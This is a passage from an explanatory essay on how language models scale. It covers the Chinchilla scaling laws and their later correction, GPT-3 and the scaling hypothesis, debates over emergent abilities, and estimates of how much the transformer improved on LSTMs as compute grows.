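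SimpleFold therefore resembles Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, which played without searching but had learned from Stockfish's searches. In both cases, a general transformer learned to approximate the output of a more specialised system and scored below it. Every version of SimpleFold in the comparison trained on predicted structures, so the comparison does not measure how well the same design would do with experimental data alone. The specialised assumptions may no longer be necessary in the model itself, but they helped produce most of its training examples.

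## Language models: one design made larger

Language models have far more training examples available than SimpleFold had, because any page of text contains hundreds. The model learns to predict each word from the text before it, so the correct answer is already on the page and nobody has to label anything.

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives probability $p$ to the token that does come next, its loss at that position is $-\ln p$. A probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, and 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over a huge amount of text.

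### Why predicting text takes many skills

Almost any knowledge can help a model predict the next word. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, describes how in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. He measures error in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely options. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs cuts that to about 5, learning to spell cuts it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together brings it just under 3. The model's sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits. People reach about 0.7.

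Once a model has learned the easy patterns, the remaining savings are small, though they require harder skills. Suppose a 73-character sentence says that Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that cannot tell whether to call Janelle "he" or "she" wastes one bit, or 0.014 bits per character of the sentence. Most sentences contain no such pronoun, so the average waste over all text is lower still. Keeping track of whether someone in a story has died, or knowing that ice cream does not melt in a freezer, saves even less.

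This argument shows that a perfect predictor would need such skills, but not that training would produce them. Gwern says he had never found it convincing. Learning to reason might have required more text than exists, or a network too large to build. A model might also have kept absorbing facts without learning anything deeper.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set of these laws for language models in 2020. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

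$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

$E$ is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. These two terms make up the reducible loss.

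Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger network has to train on fewer tokens. When $N$ and $D$ are chosen to give the lowest loss, the penalties for limited parameters and limited data stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows. Halving the reducible loss therefore means halving both penalties. With the published exponents, this takes $2^{1/0.34}$, or 7.7, times as many parameters and $2^{1/0.28}$, or 11.9, times as many tokens, which together require about 91 times the compute.

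The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They got

$$L(N,D) = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. Rounding the exponents for publication made the fit worse. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated that error margins as narrow as the original paper's would have required about 600,000 training runs.

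With the corrected exponents, halving the reducible loss takes 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as many tokens, or about 49 times the compute. This estimate is uncertain, and shifting both exponents by one standard error changes it to about 40 or 60. Halving the reducible loss again would take another 49 times the compute, or about 2,400 times the original amount.

### An idea about how to enlarge

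Hoffmann and colleagues found that researchers had been increasing model size too much and training text too little. Kaplan and colleagues had advised anyone with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. But they had taken some of their measurements partway through long runs, before the training program had reduced its step size. This made short runs look less effective than they would have been if planned as short runs, which skewed the estimated split between model size and text. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the step-size schedule to the length of each run and found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

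DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which used about the same training compute as the company's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. The losses below come from the corrected formula. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
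| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The corrected formula implies that a well-proportioned model could match Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, so the compute-equivalent gain from this idea was about 2. Chinchilla also used a better version of gradient descent, which may account for some of its higher test scores. It beat a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on most of the tests where the researchers compared them.

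The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens for each parameter, has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those of the networks it described. They repeated the fit with three ways of counting parameters and got a ratio of about 20 each time. But the rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute and does not include the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run.

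Chinchilla's formula is less reliable for predicting the loss of much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one full collection of training runs, the two fit almost equally well, explaining 99.8% and 99.5% of the variation in loss. In a harder test on the same collection, the new formula explained 99.5% and Chinchilla's 95.4%. So the evidence that loss falls smoothly is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve, and a forecast for a model thousands of times larger depends heavily on which curve is used.

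### GPT-3 and systems built for one task

A lower loss matters only if it lets people do something new or stop doing work that used to be necessary. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe how researchers used to design a separate network for each language task. By 2018, they could instead train one transformer on general text and then fine-tune it for each task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. They no longer needed a separate design for each task, but they still needed a new set of examples.

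GPT-3 often made the fine-tuning unnecessary too. Users wrote a few examples of a task into the prompt, followed by a new case, and the model continued the pattern with no change to its parameters. OpenAI used nearly the same design as for GPT-2, its 2019 model, but with 117 times as many parameters. The table gives GPT-3's scores out of 100 with a few examples in the prompt, alongside the best earlier results.

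| Test | Task | GPT-3 | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer general knowledge questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| CoQA | Answer a series of questions about a passage | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE | Average over eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| RACE-h | Answer high-school English exam questions | 46.8 | 90.0 |
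| DROP | Count and calculate from a passage | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| WiC | Judge if a word means the same in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 did best where the task resembled ordinary text or depended on facts. On TriviaQA, it narrowly beat a system that could look things up in 21 million documents. It did badly when it had to compare two pieces of text, and on WiC it did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, while some fine-tuned models take in the words on both sides at once. If so, an assumption built into the design hurt GPT-3, and making the model 117 times as large did not make up for it.

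Results on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, show roughly how much compute can stand in for labelled examples. GPT-3 scored 77.7%, while a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller model, scored 79%. Training GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute. For this task alone, collecting labelled examples would have cost far less than training GPT-3. But RoBERTa needed new examples and further training for each task, whereas GPT-3 could attempt all of them without retraining.

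People still had to work out how to phrase tasks for the models. The usual wording of LAMBADA did not make clear that the answer must be a single word, so Brown and colleagues rewrote it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several solved examples. This raised GPT-3's score by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20, so anyone who had tested the format only on the smallest model would have rejected it.

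GPT-3's training text also contained some of the test questions, because a bug caused the researchers to miss them when filtering. They rescored the model on questions with no detected overlap and usually found little difference. They marked two sets of results as doubtful, but neither is in the table.

### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern concluded from GPT-3 that the same approach could go much further. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly, such as a transformer or a convolutional network, they can simply train bigger versions and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". He expects this because such behavior is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data. The weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one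 at a time, and that compute helps mainly by letting them test candidates and then enlarge whatever works.

Gwern's explanation resembles the lottery-ticket account of the parity puzzle, except that some of the small networks inside the big one memorise and others compute. Memorising works better at first, because a table of a few thousand sums takes up less room in a network than a general method of addition. But there are 8.1 billion ways to add a pair of five-digit numbers, so with enough varied examples, the general method takes up less room. Grokking experiments have shown small networks switching from memorising to computing in this way. Gwern speculated that the same happens with logic and causal reasoning.

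Gwern also overstated how much lower GPT-3's loss was than GPT-2's. He wrote that it had roughly halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second comes from a formula that gives natural units. In natural units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter. Even that is approximate, because the two models were tested on different collections of text. The correction makes it harder to guess abilities from loss, because a smaller change in loss accompanied the same large change in abilities. Gwern said he knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do, or who could do so for its successors.

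In 2022 he reviewed the hypothesis in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and later added notes on how his forecasts turned out. He had been right that companies would stop adding parameters so quickly after Chinchilla, and he thinks he was largely right that neural networks would take over the analysis of tables. He had also expected the largest image models to stop being fooled by deliberately altered pictures, but he marks that forecast as unproven. He thought simple multilayer perceptrons might replace transformers, since differences between architectures seemed to disappear at scale. He later called them "distinctly inferior", and developers don't use them in practice. This counts against a very strong reading of the hypothesis, in which any general design would work.

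### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, was poor at most arithmetic, but the largest, GPT-3, reliably added and subtracted two-digit numbers and usually got three-digit problems right. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called such abilities emergent, meaning absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They argued that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they were right, a laboratory enlarging a model could predict its loss fairly well but would have almost no idea what it would be able to do.

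Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives the gist of their argument: if a score depends on the $n$th power of something that improves smoothly, a few widely spaced measurements will look like a leap. Suppose an answer has five digits, each digit is right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^5$:

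| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

As models grow, their scores stay near zero and then jump if researchers count only perfect answers, but rise steadily if they count correct digits. The gap between model sizes makes the jump look more sudden, since GPT-3 had 13 times as many parameters as the next-largest model.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that smooth scores can mislead as well. One such score, the probability a model gives to the correct option in a multiple-choice question, can rise while the wrong options become just as probable, so a rise does not show that the model can tell the correct option from the wrong ones. Another, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. On a test with four options per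 question, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 97% and the others 1% each has an average Brier score of 1.44. A model that always gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75, which looks like a big improvement even though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

The paper proposes defining an emergent ability by training loss instead of model size, as one that only models with a lower loss have. It reports tipping points in loss that remain even with continuous scores. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also cites another reply, by Lu and colleagues, who attribute most supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. On their account, a larger model has become better at using a few general skills instead of acquiring dozens of separate new ones.

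The scoring objection seems right about arithmetic but less convincing about tests where performance stays at chance on every sensible measure. It matters more for forecasting than for use. Someone who needs correct sums gains nothing from answers with four of five digits right, but if accuracy per digit rises smoothly, researchers can use small models to estimate how large a useful one would have to be. A flat curve is weak evidence either way, since the networks in the parity experiments were making progress long before their accuracy improved.

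### Skills learned one at a time

A language model's loss can fall smoothly while its abilities appear suddenly if the model learns many separate skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which they call quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. A third assumption, described in *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), is that frequency of use follows a power law, so the $k$th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

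If a network has learned the first $n$ skills, its remaining loss comes from all the rarer ones:

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If every skill takes up about the same number of parameters, the number of skills $n$ is proportional to the number of parameters $N$, and the part of the loss that depends on $N$ falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. A network can learn each skill abruptly, but there are so many skills that the loss appears to fall smoothly. With the corrected exponent of 0.348, a network needs 7.3 times as many skills to halve this part of its loss.

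Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They also grouped the predictions of real language models that seemed to rely on the same skill, and found that the groups' frequencies roughly followed a power law with a suitable exponent. They call this finding tentative.

The model's predictions about data are less accurate. A skill that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as much text before the network has seen it often enough, so the loss due to limited data should fall as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. This gives an exponent of 0.26, while Besiroglu and colleagues measured 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with longer training. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which networks learn skills one at a time, each starting when the one before is finished. The Domino model predicts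 equal exponents for size and training time, which is closer to the corrected values of 0.348 and 0.366. The paper does not claim that it fully describes scaling.

If something like this is true, people can save compute by choosing a model's training text. Web text contains far more gossip and advertising than mathematical proofs, so a model trained on a random sample of it will learn many skills that are less useful before it learns to prove theorems. If proofs were ten times as common in the training text, a model could be trained on the same number of them in a tenth of the tokens. Somebody has to decide which skills matter and find or write text that uses them, which Brooks would count as building knowledge in.

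### How much further enlargement can go

In 2020, Brown and colleagues already thought that scaling up models trained only to predict text would probably stop bringing improvements. They wrote that this training gives every token equal weight and the model no experience of the physical world. GPT-3 was also trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. They suggested adding images, reinforcement learning and training on human preferences.

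The scaling law itself implies one limit. If only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens existed, then by the corrected formula even an infinitely large network trained on them would lower the loss only from 1.97 to 1.89. That drop is about half of the reducible loss. The other half comes from limited data, and enlarging the network could not remove it. More text than this exists, but larger models also need more. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens.

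Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's builders and a co-founder of OpenAI, made the shortage of data part of a broader argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said that training bigger models on more text had given companies a low-risk way to spend money, but the text was running out, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do. He also saw models' much weaker ability to generalise than people's as a problem for research to solve. However, companies have found other things to enlarge, including reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Sutskever still expected the new age of research to have very big computers.

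Sara Hooker, former head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance has become unreliable. Scaling laws predict loss better than they predict useful abilities, and small recent models often beat much larger old ones. Chinchilla was an early example, beating a model more than seven times its size. These results show that methods improved, but they don't show that making models larger has stopped working. A 2021 chess program can beat a 2013 one even when the newer program runs on a slower machine, yet both play better on a faster one. To show that scaling is dying, Hooker would need cases where a larger model built with the same recent method performs little better. Her point is stronger as advice about spending, because a laboratory that can halve its compute with a better method may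 have no reason to double its hardware.

Sutton's objection is more surprising because many people consider language models the best example of his bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that these models learn to imitate what people say, rather than learning what happens in the world when they act. They have no goal beyond predicting text, so they get no feedback on whether an action was right. In his view, imitation is another way of putting human knowledge into a machine, and systems that learn from their own experience will eventually overtake those that imitate people.

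Patel answered that imitation can provide a starting point for learning from experience. Go provides evidence for both men's views, because AlphaGo started from human games, while AlphaZero later did better without them. But the rules of Go make it easy for a program to check who won. Few tasks outside games and mathematics have results that are as easy to check, so starting from human text may remain useful for much longer in other fields.

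Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks that text is the wrong source for much of what people and animals know. A child learns how objects move by watching and handling them, and people never write most of this down. He wants systems that learn from video to predict an abstract representation of what will happen, rather than every detail. Brown and colleagues noticed a related weakness in GPT-3, which had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. Gwern argues instead that people's writing contains so many traces of the physical world that a good enough predictor must learn about it. Developers can also train transformers on images and video, so LeCun could be right about text and still wrong that a very different design is needed.

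The best systems have kept improving during this dispute. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Besiroglu and colleagues did their work, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The top score rose from 150 in August 2025, for GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the period since September 2024.

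This makes it hard to argue that AI in general has stalled, but Sutskever and Hooker did not say that it would. The index measures finished systems, which gained from more compute, better data and new training methods together, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from scaling up. In chess, Hippke separated the effect of hardware from that of software by running an old program on new hardware. The equivalent test for language models would be to train GPT-3's design on GPT-3's kind of text with the compute of 2026.

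## From recurrent networks to transformers: ideas that pay only at scale

GPT-3 was a very large transformer, a design introduced only three years earlier, in 2017. Before the transformer, the leading language models were recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). Reaching the same results by scaling up LSTMs would have taken more compute. Estimates range from a few times as much to many thousands of times as much, largely because the transformer's advantage seems to grow with the size of the training run.

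### Reading in order or all at once

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, which is a list of numbers. At each token, it calculates what fraction $r_t$ of each old number to retain and what fraction $s_t$ of some new content $g_t$ to store. The memory then becomes

$$c_t = r_t c_{t-1} + s_t g_t.$$

If $r_t$ is always 0.9, about a third of an old number survives ten tokens and almost none of it survives 100. If $r_t$ is always 0.999, about 90% survives 100 tokens, so an LSTM can learn to keep a fact over a long stretch of text. But its memory has a fixed size, so new facts take space from old ones, and the network has to drop some before later text shows which ones matter.

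Each step of an LSTM also needs the result of the step before, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in order, and adding processors does not reduce that number. Engineers can train on many passages in parallel, but graphics processors work best when they do a huge number of identical operations at once, and an LSTM makes that difficult.

A transformer keeps a separate representation of every token. From each one it calculates three lists of numbers, called a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Leaving out a scaling constant, token $i$ draws on an earlier token $j$ with weight

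$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \leq i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}},$$

and then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. If the query for "she" matches the key for "Janelle", the pronoun can draw directly on the name, whether it is five tokens back or 800. In an LSTM, the name would have to survive 800 updates.

During training, the whole passage is available from the start, so a computer can process all positions together in a few large multiplications. A transformer still writes new text one token at a time. The drawback is that the number of pairs of tokens grows with the square of the passage's length, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to 50 million for 10,000.

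Parallel training mostly saves time, not arithmetic. The compute-equivalent gain counts only operations, so it leaves out one of the transformer's main practical advantages.

### How an advantage grows with compute

Suppose an old method has a reducible loss of $aC^{-\alpha}$ after training with compute $C$, and a new method has a reducible loss of $bC^{-\beta}$. The compute-equivalent gain $f(C)$ then satisfies

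$$b\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-\beta} = aC^{-\alpha}.$$

Solving for $f(C)$ gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain keeps growing with compute. For example, let $\alpha = 0.06$ and $\beta = 0.09$, and suppose the two methods perform equally well at $10^{12}$ FLOP. The gain is then proportional to the cube root of compute:

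| Compute used by the old method | Compute the new method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 10 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 100 |
| 10²¹ | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |

At $10^{12}$ FLOP, the new method has no advantage over the old one, and below that the old method is better. With more compute, the gain from switching rises to 1,000 without any further algorithmic improvement.

The answer also depends on which method's budget we start from. If the new method uses $10^{21}$ FLOP, the old one would need about $3 \times 10^{25}$ to match it, more than 30,000 times as much.

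### The 22,000-fold estimate

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used the published results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly methods had improved. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and assumed that each year of progress makes parameters and training tokens more effective by a constant percentage. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months.

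At that rate, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014, the first year for which Ho and colleagues knew a model's training compute, to 2023. Later work often quotes the figure for 2012 to 2023. Compute grew about a millionfold, so Ho and colleagues concluded that it had contributed more than better algorithms had.

They also warned against trusting the 22,000 figure. Their data showed no gain of even 10,000, and the extrapolation did not account for the possibility that some ideas help more at larger scales.

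Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 7.2 for the transformer alone, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They assumed that switching to a transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every size, which rules out an advantage that grows strongly with compute. If the advantage did grow, their method would have counted much of that growth as general yearly progress, because models were getting bigger every year. They also tried formulas with different or changing exponents, which fitted almost as well, so the historical record could not show whether the advantage grew with compute. Ratings of chess programs had the same problem, because hardware and software improved together.

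### Removing the improvements one at a time

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the newer components saved little computing power. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the signals before each layer's main calculation rather than after it. A better version of gradient descent gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of representing word order 1.44, and a newer nonlinear function 1.17. Different schedules for changing the step size made a difference of less than 5%.

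The changes also gave smaller gains in combination. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but making all four together gave only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than a Model T because its other parts do not suit the engine. Judging the modern engine by that test would overrate it. Even the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave only a 7.9-fold gain at this loss.

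They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The gain of 7.9 was for a reducible loss of 3.4. At a lower reducible loss of 2.5, it was 29. They fitted a power law to each design's best results:

| Design | Reducible loss after training with compute $C$ |
|---|---|
| LSTM | $39.7\,C^{-0.067}$ |
| Transformer with older components | $74.9\,C^{-0.089}$ |
| Modern transformer | $86.2\,C^{-0.093}$ |

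The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the refinements since 2017 help about equally at every size. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, by the formula for $f(C)$.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which is on the trend line for notable models in 2023, and combined them with results from other studies. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add up, which gives each change a share of the total:

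| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total. Most of the remaining 12% comes from an assumed gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

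By this rough estimate, if the field had only enlarged the LSTM, matching a 2023 model trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP would have taken about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The compute used to train notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so the field would have reached that amount nearly six years later, assuming anyone could have trained such an LSTM in a reasonable time. The delay would have lengthened as models improved.

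The same changes help far less in small runs. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold by which hardware would improve in ten years under Moore's law.

The measured pace of progress therefore depends on the model used for comparison. If developers trained one modern mixture-of-experts design with more compute each year and changed nothing else, its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

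### Balancing model size and text

The change from Kaplan's advice, which favoured larger models, to Chinchilla's, which was to increase model size and training text equally, involved no new kind of network. The two recommendations are nearly the same for small runs but differ more as runs get larger.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, Kaplan's advice amounts to

$$N = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6 \times 10^{4}\,C^{0.27}.$$

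At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, this means training a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best use of that compute is to train one with about 10 billion parameters on about 210 billion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from rebalancing with the constants as first published. The corrected ones give smaller gains:

| Training compute | Gain with the published constants | Gain with the corrected constants |
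|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 | 8 |

The gain still grows with compute, so the correction doesn't change the argument. The total also stays at 3,360, because the researchers had measured well-balanced transformers and then divided out the effect of rebalancing. A smaller gain from rebalancing therefore means a larger gain from the transformer, about 550. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's advice.

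Part of Kaplan's error came from experimenting on small models. His team did not count the parameters in the table that converts tokens into numbers, which make up a much larger share of a small network than of a big one.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues' own models were smaller still, with at most 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, neither of the largest models used much more than $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the 2023 figures depend on extrapolating the curves to about 100,000 times as much compute. Even the gain of 29 may depend partly on extrapolation, because by the fitted curve an LSTM would need about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to reach that loss.

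The token table is a problem here too. With 50,257 tokens and 384 numbers for each, it takes up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. That leaves only about 1.2 million to process the text, compared with roughly 16 million in the largest transformer. The LSTM also had just one layer, because two-layer versions did worse at every size the researchers tried, but a second layer might help in a much larger network.

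The training setup could bias the comparison in either direction. Both designs trained on passages of 128 tokens, which gave the transformer little chance to use its ability to connect distant tokens. Ho and colleagues suggest that its advantage may be larger on passages of more than 1,000 tokens. But the LSTM's training program traced each error back through only 32 tokens, so the LSTM had little opportunity to learn longer connections.

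Small errors in the exponents greatly change the result when extrapolating this far. The gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's is only 0.026. If it were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measurements at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. Hoffmann and colleagues, using different text and a different way of dividing it into tokens, measured an exponent of 0.154 for transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093, a difference more than twice the size of that gap. A study with a setup similar to Gundlach and colleagues' also found exponents close to 0.093, so their measurement is probably sound for these conditions, but the gap might differ under others.

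Training settings also matter. One small LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 with the settings an earlier study recommended to 5.9 when the researchers turned off dropout. By the LSTM's fitted curve, achieving the same improvement through scale would take about eight times as much compute, which is roughly the measured gap between the designs at small scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponents.

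Other evidence is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs when modelling speech, but several studies of other designs have found little difference in scaling exponents. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for the link between model size and measured efficiency might cut Ho and colleagues' estimate about tenfold, to around 2,200. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM probably grows with compute, but its size at the scale of 2023 is uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction.

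The estimate may also be too low in one respect. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts models gained much more than a factor of 2 over ordinary transformers, with an estimated gain of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one and 20 at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. In both studies, the gain grows with compute.

### Gains from better text

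None of these experiments tested improvements in training text. Researchers cannot directly compare the losses of models trained on different text, because some text is easier to predict. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. They took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations of design and text with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP.

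Better text gave a 12-fold gain over the period, and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han found the two mostly independent, but their combined figure is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. All the designs were transformers, so the study did not measure the gain from replacing LSTMs. Its results fit well with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later refinements to the transformer saved little compute, and suggest that better text may explain much of the progress they could not account for. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most measured progress might come from better data, and much of it from scaling up a few ideas whose value grows with compute.

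Carefully selecting training text may help less as models grow. A small network has limited capacity, so poor text crowds out useful knowledge, while a large one can absorb both. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helps small training runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. The same happened with convolution in image models, where the gain fell from a factor of about two to about one, or no gain, as training runs grew. In both cases, more compute reduced the need for knowledge that people had supplied.

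### When compute and ideas need each other

The transformer is different because more compute made the idea more valuable. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one raises the value of the other. According to Gundlach and colleagues' curves, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM but only about 1,700 times as much with a modern transformer, so the idea also made additional compute more useful. Compute and ideas can still replace each other here, since a large enough LSTM would match a given transformer, but the LSTM needs a larger multiple of the transformer's compute as the target loss gets lower.

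Patel and Han think better model designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible. As networks grow, training can become unstable, and processors can run out of memory. An idea that prevents such failures may save no compute in a small run that would have succeeded anyway, so measuring compute savings can miss its contribution altogether.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use two simple formulas to show what is at stake. Let $A$ be the quality of algorithms and $T$ the compute used in training. Researchers usually assume that capability is $A \times T$, so that better algorithms always help. An extreme alternative is

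$$\min(A,T) \times T.$$

If $A = 10$ and $T = 100$, capability is 1,000. Raising $A$ to 100 increases it to 10,000, but raising $A$ further does nothing until $T$ also increases. If AI development worked like this, progress with a fixed amount of compute would eventually stop, however many ideas people had.

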